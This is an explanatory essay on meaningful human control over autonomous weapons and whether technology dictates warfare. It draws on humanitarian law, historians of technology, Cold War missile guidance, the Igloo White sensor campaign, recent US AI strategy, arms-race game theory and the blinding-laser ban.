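# Meaningful human control over weapons, and whether technology dictates how wars are fought

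## What human control and technological determinism mean

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep substantial rather than nominal control over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013. Diplomats, soldiers and lawyers have used it to debate autonomous weapons ever since, though they disagree about what it demands. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates what societies do. On this view, once machines can find and strike targets faster than people can, armies will hand the job to them, whatever their governments have promised.

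If that prediction is right, a treaty on human control could at best delay the loss of control. If it is even partly wrong, any loss of control results from choices that particular people could have made differently.

### From sensor to strike

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Nearly the same definition appears in the working draft from the Geneva talks and in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict.

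Suppose an air force uses a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area while it searches, to attack enemy radars. Before launch, the crew set the search area and flight time. They also load a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing to hit, which here means the signals that a certain type of military radar emits. In flight, the munition's software compares the radio emissions its sensor picks up with the profile. When the two match closely enough, the munition dives on the source and explodes, without anyone approving the dive. The crew chose the type of radar, the area and the time of the attack, but not the particular radar, and they may not learn until later which one they hit.

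The definition depends only on a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. A drone that flies itself to the front, or stays locked on to a tank its pilot has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. The ICRC also excludes AI decision-support systems, the software that proposes or ranks targets for people who formally decide whether to attack. But a weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to qualify. A landmine has a sensor (a pressure plate) and a crude target profile (anything heavy enough), and after a soldier has laid it, whoever steps on it sets it off. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* points out that engineers could make the critical functions of any weapon system autonomous.

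Armed forces use today's autonomous weapons, apart from mines, mainly against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC worries that militaries are now loosening these limits by using more mobile weapons against more kinds of target in more places.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand places a person in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation.

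These labels describe a person's place in the sequence but reveal almost nothing about what that person can do there. An operator who approves a strike every minute from a list of coordinates is in the loop, and so is a commander who spends a day studying images of one building. A supervisor whose gun fires two seconds after detection is on the loop but has no time to press the stop button. A crew that releases a munition to operate over open sea for ten minutes, against a type of warship whose signature they know well, is out of the loop but can still predict fairly closely what will happen.

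Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for military professionals, argues that a person must have control at the time of use, and that human input at earlier stages is no substitute. Armed forces may therefore have to run some systems at human speed and give up part of the advantage that made those systems attractive. Users also need to understand both the weapon and the place where they are using it. The article draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which sorts the available controls into three groups: limits on the weapon's parameters, such as target type and operating time; limits on the environment, such as keeping civilians out; and arrangements for people to supervise and intervene, which is the only group that the "loop" labels cover.

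### What an attacker has to judge

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Each duty depends on facts that can change between a weapon's launch and its impact.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Some objects, such as warships and air-defence radars, are military by nature, and a sensor has a fair chance of identifying them. Others become targets only because of how they are being used. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it is used that way, and a truck of the same shape may be carrying families away from the fighting. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier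 laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise a rifle can produce similar sensor readings.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula converts one into the other, and both change with circumstances. Destroying the radar in the example may bring a large advantage on the morning of an air raid and little the day after. Its crew may have parked it in a field or beside a block of flats. The people who launch the munition do not know which, so they have to weigh every strike it might make anywhere in the search area during its flight.

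Precautions are the practical steps that spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and the timing with civilian harm in mind, giving a warning when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The law requires the precautions that are feasible in the situation. The ICRC concludes that an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying the chosen weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon would have left time to stop the strike and reduce the harm, the law may require the attacker to use that one.

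The ICRC interprets the law as requiring humans to make the legal judgement about every strike that could follow before they switch the weapon on. It considers this possible only under tight limits on target type, area and duration, and it wants a new treaty to impose those limits and ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC is an advocate on this issue as well as an expert, and it acknowledges that states disagree about how much of this is already required by existing law.

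The main forum for that disagreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, and a Group of Governmental Experts under the treaty has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017.

### Do machines make history?

Technological determinism combines a claim about technology with a claim about society. The first is that invention follows a fixed path, each step leading to the next regardless of what anyone wants. The second is that a given technology determines how people will live, work or fight. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone may think that target-recognising drones were bound to arrive and still believe that armies are free to decide how to use them. Someone else may think that governments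 could easily have declined to fund such drones, but that any army that has them will inevitably change how it fights.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, an essay historians still debate, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) considered the two claims separately. He began with Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He came close to agreeing that invention follows a set path. He argued that inventors working separately often reach the same device at about the same time, technology seldom leaps, and its broad direction seems predictable decades ahead. He thought this was because people cannot apply knowledge that nobody has or build what their workshops are unable to make. Hero of Alexandria had a toy steam engine in antiquity, but industrial steam power had to wait for founders who could cast large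 iron cylinders accurately. Heilbroner claimed only that these arguments made a set path plausible.

Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effect on society. A steam-driven factory needs managers and workers who keep a strict schedule, but it can run without capitalists, as the Soviet Union demonstrated by using much the same machinery under a different political order. He also conceded that societies steer invention through what they reward. Manufacture with interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James. In this view, technology strongly influences how people organise production but leaves much of their politics open.

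Heilbroner explicitly set aside the technology of war, so applying his argument to armies extends it beyond its original scope. His closing thought is still relevant to them. He suggested that determinism is the problem of a particular period, when technology changes quickly while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". Determinism is then partly a description of weak institutions, which people can strengthen.

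In the 1990s the political scientist Bruce Bimber noticed that writers were using "technological determinism" to mean three different things. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want. In the normative sense, people let efficiency and productivity override their political and ethical standards, so technology appears to run on its own. In the unintended consequences sense, people cannot foresee or control all the effects of what they build, even when they choose carefully. Bimber thought that only the first should be called technological determinism, since the second depends on people's attitudes and the third on their ignorance.

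The distinction is useful for weapons because much talk of inevitability sounds nomological, as if physical laws compelled the outcome, but describes something else. An army that drops human approval because it measures only speed fits the normative sense. An army that buys software to help its analysts, and finds two years later that they approve whatever the software proposes, has run into an unintended consequence.

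### Momentum and social shaping

Without accepting determinism, the historian Thomas Hughes tried to explain why many large systems look unstoppable from the inside. In *Technological Momentum* (1994), he argued that society shapes technological systems when they are young, but that the systems increasingly shape society as they mature. He counted the firms, engineers, regulators and schools around the hardware as part of the system. His main case is an American electricity holding company of the 1920s. By then, so many investors, engineers and customer industries depended on it that only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could change its course.

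Hughes's military example is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Some of its leading scientists had expected production to stop after a few bombs and the return of peace. Instead, between 1945 and 1947, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expanded the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, persuaded General Electric to operate the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and funded new laboratories and university research. Groves deliberately created much of the programme's momentum. Hughes concluded that momentum "is not irresistible", and that people can shape a system most easily before political and economic interests have gathered around it. Later they have to press on several parts of it at once, as consumers, foreign competitors and legislators did with the American car industry after the oil embargo of 1973.

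Scholars of the social shaping of technology go further and deny that technology has a path of its own. Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts* argues this using the history of the bicycle. Young athletic men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as fast and manly, and makers built even bigger front wheels for them. Women and older riders thought it was dangerous because it could throw them over the handlebars, so makers also produced designs with a lower wheel and a saddle further back. The air tyre was promoted as a cure for vibration, but most engineers thought it was hideous and sporting cyclists saw no use for it. The cyclists accepted it after it began winning races, as a way to go faster. There was no single best design to discover, because different groups wanted different things from the bicycle. Hughes objected that this replaces technological determinism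 with a social determinism in which society is the only cause.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, take a more moderate view. They accept that technology affects how people live together, though never as a single sufficient cause, and reject the claim that it follows its own fixed course. The stirrup, for example, did not lead to feudalism in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, although one famous theory credits it with creating feudalism by making fighting on horseback far more effective and so expensive that society had to reorganise to support a class of mounted warriors. American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 rocket and ended up with significantly different missiles. MacKenzie and Wajcman's practical objection is that people who think technology changes by itself will ask how to adapt to it and never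 how to direct it.

*Dilemmas of Determinism*, in a companion to the philosophy of technology, observes that some of the disagreement about determinism comes from the scale at which people look at history. The spread of gunpowder looks inevitable over five centuries, but in the records of one arsenal it looks like the result of a series of arguments about money.

MacKenzie and Wajcman count war as a case of social shaping, although technology can seem to set its own course there. They judge that states have shaped technology most of all by sponsoring military work. States at war, or afraid of it, feel forced to adopt new technology because they expect defeat if they fall behind. This compulsion is real, but it comes from rival states rather than from the technology itself. The difference matters because states have sometimes agreed with their rivals to forgo a weapon, which would be impossible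 if a law of nature compelled them to adopt it.

The belief that technology dictates how wars are fought adds to the pressure on human control. *Technological Determinism(s) and the Study of War* (Walton, 2019) finds that soldiers and political leaders often treat technology as what transforms warfare, while military historians have seldom examined that assumption. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe it does, and their belief has "real consequences". A ministry convinced that human control is bound to disappear will not fund the training, slower interfaces or negotiations that might preserve it.

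Any weapon that can act without its user raises two questions. The first is what makes control over it meaningful: what the user must know, how much time they need, and what limits must already be set on the weapon when they switch it on. The second is what determines whether that control lasts, which might be the technology itself, a rival's next move, or an official's decision to buy one design rather than another.

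## Missile accuracy and the automated battlefield: how planners come to see technology as destiny

American nuclear missiles grew steadily more accurate throughout the Cold War. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed the engineers who had designed the guidance systems and the officials who had chosen among them. He concluded that accuracy improved because particular organisations wanted it to, although many observers had assumed it was the natural result of engineering progress.

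### Who wanted accurate missiles

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts, so its guidance system has to set the right course before the engines stop. Inertial guidance does this without any external signal. Gyroscopes track direction, accelerometers measure each push the missile receives, and a computer adds up the pushes to work out speed and position. Engineers express accuracy as the "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads should land.

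How much accuracy matters depends on the target. A large nuclear warhead can land a kilometre from the centre of a city and still destroy it. A missile in a concrete silo survives all but a very close explosion, and by the usual rule of thumb, halving the miss distance helps as much against a silo as making the bomb eight times as powerful. The US Air Force and Navy had the same science available and faced the same enemy, but they disagreed about accuracy. The Air Force wanted to hit military targets such as silos, so it sought better guidance with every generation of missile. The Navy regarded its submarine-launched missiles as weapons for retaliating against cities, and actively opposed making them more accurate.

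The science also left engineers a choice of designs. They could steer a missile by radio, inertial instruments, star sightings or, later, satellite. Gyroscope builders disagreed about whether to float the spinning part in liquid, support it on gas or suspend it in an electric field. Charles Stark Draper, whose laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology championed inertial guidance, won some of these arguments by force of personality. His laboratory had the guidance system for the MX missile ready before the government decided to develop the missile.

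MacKenzie accepted that, once inertial guidance had matured, progress looked smooth and predictable. He attributed this to "an institutionalized pattern" with a "self-fulfilling prophecy" at its centre. The Air Force expected gyroscopes to keep improving, so it paid for the work that improved them, and the result confirmed the expectation. Methods that nobody expected to succeed got less money and fell behind.

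MacKenzie found equally ordinary motives in the plans for using the missiles. *from Inventing Accuracy* (Beauman, 2020) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that if nuclear war had broken out early in 1961, the United States would have aimed at least 170 nuclear weapons at Moscow. A tiny fraction of them would have destroyed the city. He thought the main reason for the number was that no branch of the armed services would give up the Soviet capital for a less prestigious target. He warned that the story was poorly documented, so it illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

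Dietrich Schroeer, who reviewed MacKenzie's book for the American Physical Society (APS) in 1994, agreed that greater accuracy had not been inevitable. But he thought MacKenzie had underestimated the pull of a "sweet and beautiful" technology, which was even harder to pass up because engineers could reach high accuracy by several routes. Even the reluctant Navy ended up with better guidance, because its newer missiles flew further and small errors at engine cut-off grow with distance. Schroeer called this pressure a technological imperative. He wrote that institutions can resist it only if they put up an active barrier.

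His objection shows that refusal takes continuing effort, and the Navy's later history supports him, since its Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, was accurate enough to attack silos. But Schroeer's imperative works through what people want. The Navy wanted longer range, and Draper wanted to build the most perfect instrument he could. Anyone hoping to limit a weapon has to deal with such wishes.

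### Wiring the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Draper's laboratory delivered the accuracy it promised. The American effort to automate the search for targets during the Vietnam War went much less well.

By the spring of 1966 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time, had suggested a 160-mile barrier of minefields, wire and strongpoints across Vietnam and Laos to stop troops and supplies moving south. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) recounts what followed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, objected that the barrier would take six or seven divisions and up to four years. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, also opposed it, and later wrote that no fence, "electronic or otherwise", would work without men to cover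 it by fire. McNamara turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists. They told him in August that a version relying on sensors and aircraft might be ready about a year after approval. Sixteen days later, he put a general in charge of building it, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to comment on the scientists' report.

A civilian minister therefore imposed the technology on officers who did not want it. The manned barrier in Vietnam soon failed, but the sensor network in Laos survived as Igloo White. The Air Force, which had particularly disliked the idea, ran the network from late 1967.

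Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the South. Some sensors hung in the trees and detected sound. Others detected vibrations in the ground, where they buried themselves on landing and left only an antenna that looked like a weed. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, American aircraft dropped more than 20,000 in Laos, and 80 per cent worked after landing.

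A plane circling overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where about 400 Air Force staff worked with two of the most powerful computers then available. The computers stored the position of every sensor, so when a convoy set off several sensors one after another, analysts could calculate its direction and speed and predict where it would be when the bombers arrived, sometimes within five minutes. The crews did not need to see the trucks. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that they covered "the zone we know the trucks to be in" with weapons designed to hit a wide area. Another officer boasted, "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine".

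The North Vietnamese found ways to counter the sensors. They destroyed some, drove animals up the trail to cause false reports, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool a type of sensor that detected people by chemical traces of sweat and urine. Thunder, wind and frogs also caused false alarms. Road crews built a mile or two of new route a day, and some routes had no sensors. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected.

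*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, shows how much the network depended on people. An acoustic sensor picked up sounds from up to a kilometre away in every direction, so an analyst who did not know the local roads might fail to locate the source. Most information about the trail came from people looking at it, chiefly airborne observers. American habits also helped the enemy. Aircraft bombed the same choke points every dry season, and daytime crews often returned to base when the ground staff changed shifts, leaving a gap in coverage that drivers could use.

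The large relay planes carried up to 22 people, so the Air Force tried replacing them with light aircraft meant to fly by radio control without a pilot. Each one still took off with a pilot aboard in case the radio link failed. A navigator remembered the typical pilot boarding with "his blanket, a gallon of coffee, and War and Peace". The remote-control equipment took about 46 people and $463,000 a year to run, and commanders dropped it in March 1971 to save money. The pilots had wanted to keep it because someone on the ground could fly them home if their oxygen failed and they passed out.

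The number of trucks the campaign destroyed is still uncertain. The Air Force reported 6,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff observed that the last figure greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of how many trucks North Vietnam had. Over six weeks in the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance planes found wreckage for only 7 of 103 reported kills, though Nalty cautions that some crews may have given the wrong coordinates and that the enemy dragged wrecks into the jungle. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported.

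Even on the generous count, enough supplies got through. Nalty concludes that the campaign only inconvenienced the enemy, though it cost about two billion dollars to set up and at least as much again to run.

The same kind of sensor had worked very well in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged American base, and even the sceptical Marines said so. It probably worked there because almost anyone moving around the base was hostile. Elsewhere, the network could detect movement, but an attacker also had to know who was moving. In 1972, when officials considered using sensors to monitor a ceasefire, General Lucius Clay doubted that they could "distinguish between friendly, enemy, and neutral traffic".

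### Ten years from the automated battlefield

In October 1969, a year into the campaign, Westmoreland was back in Washington as head of the Army. He told an audience of Army supporters that computers, sensors and automated fire control would soon locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*). "No more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield", he predicted. He was confident that Americans would welcome whatever could "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". The Texas Observer (1969) reported this as a future in which machines would do "more of the jobs of killing".

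He presented this future as the next step in a sequence. Armies had crowded together at Waterloo, dug trenches in the First World War, spread out with tanks in the Second and used helicopters in Vietnam. He argued that the evidence from Vietnam now revealed a battlefield that would "dictate organizations and techniques radically different from those we have now". He anticipated the objection that infantry were still bearing the brunt of the fighting, and he expected the Army to go on needing mobile troops, but he still treated this future as settled.

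In the same speech Westmoreland announced a new manager for the programme and a test centre at Fort Hood in Texas, and appealed to scientists and industry for help. The automated battlefield evidently depended on funding. His forecast of the equipment was fairly accurate, as armed forces now have much of what he described, including round-the-clock aerial surveillance and computers that match targets to weapons. He was wrong to expect the automated battlefield by 1979, and wrong about how far machines would replace the infantry.

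### From the "revolution in military affairs" to "speed wins"

American planners took up the idea again in the early 1990s under the name "revolution in military affairs". They expected sensors, networks and precision weapons to "lift the fog of war" and change how armies fought. According to Walton, military history is most prone to unspoken determinism when it deals with such revolutions, because people who write about them nearly always treat technology as a cause, and often as the main one.

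Pretorius (2008), in *The Technological Culture of War*, explains how a planning method can lead planners to assume that technology determines how wars are fought. Major equipment takes ten to thirty years to develop, and nobody can know who the enemy will be by then. Pentagon planners therefore stopped planning around particular threats and asked what capabilities any future enemy might have. They based the list on technology, so they treated any capability that looked feasible as a danger to prepare for and then as a requirement to buy. Pretorius objects that this treats the future as a single path when several are always open. She hopes to see war abolished, but she bases her account of the method on Pentagon documents.

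The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* explains how Dupuy, an American military analyst, had reached a similar conclusion from casualty figures. Weapons have become far deadlier since 1600, yet average daily casualty rates in battle have mostly fallen, with exceptions in the nineteenth century. Dupuy attributed this to soldiers changing how they fight in response to deadlier weapons. He counted only six tactical systems in history that made full use of their weapons, from Alexander's Macedonians to the German blitzkrieg, and he thought that absorbing a weapon into an army's organisation mattered more than inventing it. He allowed that strategic nuclear weapons might be an exception. His figures are evidence against predicting a war's outcome from equipment alone, though they do not settle the question for autonomous weapons.

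In 2014 the Obama administration announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to stay ahead of capable rivals with new technologies and new ways of using them. Its advocates counted nuclear weapons, meant to balance Soviet numbers, as the first offset, and stealth, surveillance and precision weapons as the second. The third relied heavily on robotics and artificial intelligence, yet Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, one of its architects, wanted people and machines to work in teams. Sherman (2022), in *Fighting in the Future Tense*, argues that the United States kept developing autonomous weapons despite growing objections abroad because its defence community shares a "strategic imaginary", a picture of future war that clashes with the norms diplomats are trying to establish.

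The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, went much further in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future", so "speed wins". He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he wanted officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". In AI research, alignment is how reliably a system does what people intend. Hegseth did not define the term or explain how he had weighed the two risks.

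Hegseth's instructions put this outlook into practice by requiring the department to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute, and commands whose exercises made no serious use of AI risked losing funding for those exercises. One of the seven leading projects would develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the sequence that ends in a strike. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth included testing and evaluation hurdles among the barriers he would now treat as "operational risks". The Department of the Navy's data and AI strategy would "push risk determinations to the lowest level".

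In his memorandum, Hegseth told officials to report how fast they deployed AI, how much people used it and what effect it had on missions. He asked for no measure of whether commanders understood the systems or could stop them. He did not order commanders to stop approving strikes, and a separate Pentagon directive covers that approval.

### The argument for inevitability

Behind these documents lies an argument that few officials set out in full:

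1. Weapons that find and strike targets without human approval are feasible, or soon will be.
2. If one state holds back, its rivals will build them anyway.
3. Combat at machine speed leaves no time for people to decide.

Therefore human control must go, whatever governments promise.

The claim about feasibility is the strongest of the three, because such weapons already exist for use against radars, missiles and ships. It is less certain how well they would work against an enemy trying to fool them. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, revisits the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" project of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys,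 which the enemy could change when it attacked. They could never test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had repaired military software in the field in Vietnam, but a nuclear exchange lasting 30 to 90 minutes would give them no chance to do so.

Parnas was judging the programming methods of his time, and engineers have far better ones now. His point about the enemy still holds, since the buckets of urine would have defeated even a flawless computer that relied on the same sensors. Lindsay generalises this point, arguing that commercial AI does well where data are plentiful, situations recur and everyone obeys the same laws, conditions that are rare in war. He also joked that war at machine speed was ten years away and always would be. AI has advanced too quickly since 2023 for the joke to be reassuring, but his point about the conditions AI needs does not depend on that forecast.

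The claim about speed is true of some weapons and much less true of others. Suppose a ship needs five seconds to detect an incoming missile and ten to launch an interceptor and hit it. A sailor who takes twenty seconds to approve the shot uses more than half of the total time, and the ship may not have that long. Now suppose an air force needs forty minutes to find a command post, two for an officer to approve the strike and ten for the missile to arrive. Removing the officer saves two minutes out of 52, or about 4 per cent, so any larger saving has to come from the search or the missile's flight.

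A determinist can answer that the other stages will get faster. If software cuts the search to two minutes and a faster missile arrives in two, the officer's two minutes become a third of the total, and commanders will begin to see the officer as the problem. The speed argument is strongest here, because automating everything around a human decision makes the decision look slow even when it takes no longer than before. But the argument still does not show that two minutes would lose the battle. Jamming creates a separate pressure towards autonomy because it cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

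Even where nobody can approve each shot, people can still exert some control by limiting the targets, area and duration beforehand, or by choosing a slower weapon. Lindsay adds that automation seldom just removes people. Replacing horses with cars created work for road builders, mechanics and petrol stations, and Igloo White needed analysts, relay crews and maintenance staff. But many people can work around a weapon without any of them controlling it. Lindsay expects military AI to bring unmanageable administrative complexity, which could keep many people busy without enabling any of them to stop a strike.

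### The race in numbers

The remaining claim is that rivals will build the weapons anyway. Whether they do depends partly on what each expects the other to do, as a simple model shows. Two countries each choose either to build weapons that operate without human control or to hold back. Higher payoffs are better, and the home country's is listed first.

| | Both restrain | Home builds alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
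|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Assurance game | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the home country does better if it builds, whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had built. Trust does not help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still build.

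The assurance game changes only the value each country places on restraint and on being ahead. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it feared that its own weapons would malfunction, start an unintended war or spread to terrorists. Now its best choice depends on the probability, *p*, that the rival will hold back. Restraint earns 4 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3*p*. Building earns 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half.

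Suppose a defence ministry puts *p* at 0.6. Restraint is worth 2.8 and building 2.6, so it holds back. Then its advisers persuade it that autonomous weapons are inevitable, and *p* falls to 0.4. Restraint is now worth 2.2 and building 2.4, so the ministry builds. The rival sees the new programme, lowers its own estimate and builds too. Both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4. The advisers can cite the rival's programme as proof that they were right, but their forecast came true only because the ministry believed it. MacKenzie found the same kind of loop in missile guidance.

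Fear of defeat makes restraint harder. If holding back alone would mean losing a war, its payoff might be −5 instead of 1. Restraint is then worth 9*p* − 5, and the ministry will hold back only if *p* is above seven eighths. Hopeful words from a rival then achieve very little. Inspections, or defences that make it less dangerous to hold back alone, might achieve more.

Nobody can infer the true payoffs from the technology, and governments argue about them. In his memorandum, Hegseth assumes that being slower is the greater danger, which makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma but may be a serious mistake in the assurance game. Rivals also respond to one another. According to Work, as reported by the Dupuy Institute, China began modernising its forces after American aircraft carriers sailed unhindered near Taiwan in 1995–96, and it studied how the United States had fought in the Gulf. Work then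 called for new American weapons to counter China's. A Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon expects a long race and intends to win it has good reason to lower *p*.

### Does war select the fastest?

The determinist's best reply is that competition between armies spreads effective weapons whatever anyone believes. Armies that adopt the more effective weapon defeat the others or frighten them into copying it. Over time only adopters remain, much as competition removes firms that make goods too expensively. On this view, MacKenzie's story of committees and personalities only describes how the winners happened to reach a result that competition would have produced anyway.

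War can weed out bad choices of weapons only if the weapons are used in battle often enough and with clear enough results. No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so American guidance improved for decades without a battle to show whether greater accuracy gave an advantage. Budgets, laboratories and expectations drove the choices instead. In Laos, the more automated side was tested in battle and failed, though North Vietnam won the war for many reasons besides its skill at fooling sensors. Dupuy's history suggests that when war does separate good choices from bad, it favours armies that combine weapons, training and organisation well. It might even favour human control, if uncontrolled weapons hit their owner's troops or are wasted on decoys.

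The reply is more convincing in a long war between similar armies, where both sides see within weeks what works. Even there, armies keep whatever wins under those conditions, which may be autonomy for one task and close supervision for another. In peacetime, governments have to guess what would work in a war, and a government that thinks one defeat would destroy it will not wait for evidence. The pressure to adopt a weapon then comes from fear of a future war, so the outcome still depends on what officials believe.

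People who want to regulate autonomous weapons often talk as if the technology were inevitable, too. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva talks, warned that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments". The warning makes sense as a deadline, given the momentum that Hughes described. But a delegate who hears it may also conclude that rivals will build the weapons whatever happens, and recommend that their own country do the same.

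## Blinding lasers, submarines and landmines: when states refused a weapon and when refusal failed

Governments have often tried to keep a usable weapon out of war, and their record tests the claim that rivals will build whatever is feasible. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) traces these attempts from the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow, which failed completely, to the treaties of recent decades. It finds that restraint is the exception but does happen, sometimes even during total war. States banned blinding lasers just as armies were about to buy them. They made rules to protect merchant crews from submarines, but broke them in both world wars. In 1997 most states renounced anti-personnel landmines by treaty, but five European countries have since left it.

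### A rifle that could burn a retina

A laser beam is silent, travels in a straight line at the speed of light, and needs power instead of ammunition. Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A stronger beam can destroy the sensor in a gunsight or the eye of the person looking through it. Binoculars make the injury worse by concentrating the beam.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. The ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few interested states objected and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts on the engineering, medicine and law. Sceptical officials asked whether it wasn't better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Human Rights Watch answered in *Blinding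 Laser Weapons* (1995) that an enemy would probably then shoot the blinded soldier. The ICRC also warned that the lasers would cost no more than ordinary rifles, so the armies that developed them would soon have to face them.

By then the weapons were close to production. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on them, and it had taken two types to the Gulf War without using them. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The next day William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support a treaty against them. In January the United States had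 been the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose such a treaty. Doswald-Beck attributes the change to a Human Rights Watch report on the American programmes, the press coverage that followed, and letters from members of Congress.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. It does not forbid them to make such lasers, and it allows blindness that results incidentally from a lawful use, such as measuring distance. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998.

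This wording left a gap. The Army described its rifle-mounted laser as a weapon against optical sights, and its lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not affect it. The Army abandoned the laser anyway. One of its officials, John Gresham, told Military & Aerospace Electronics (*Optical warfare*) that public stigma had led to the weapon's demise, so stigma stopped a weapon that the treaty might have allowed. But Human Rights Watch reported in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that the Pentagon, though it had cancelled several laser programmes, seemed to be modifying others as "dazzlers", which are supposed to blind people only temporarily.

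The ban has largely held. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) found that no state had ever used such a laser in armed conflict, and Scharre and Lamberth knew of no army that had fielded one by 2022.

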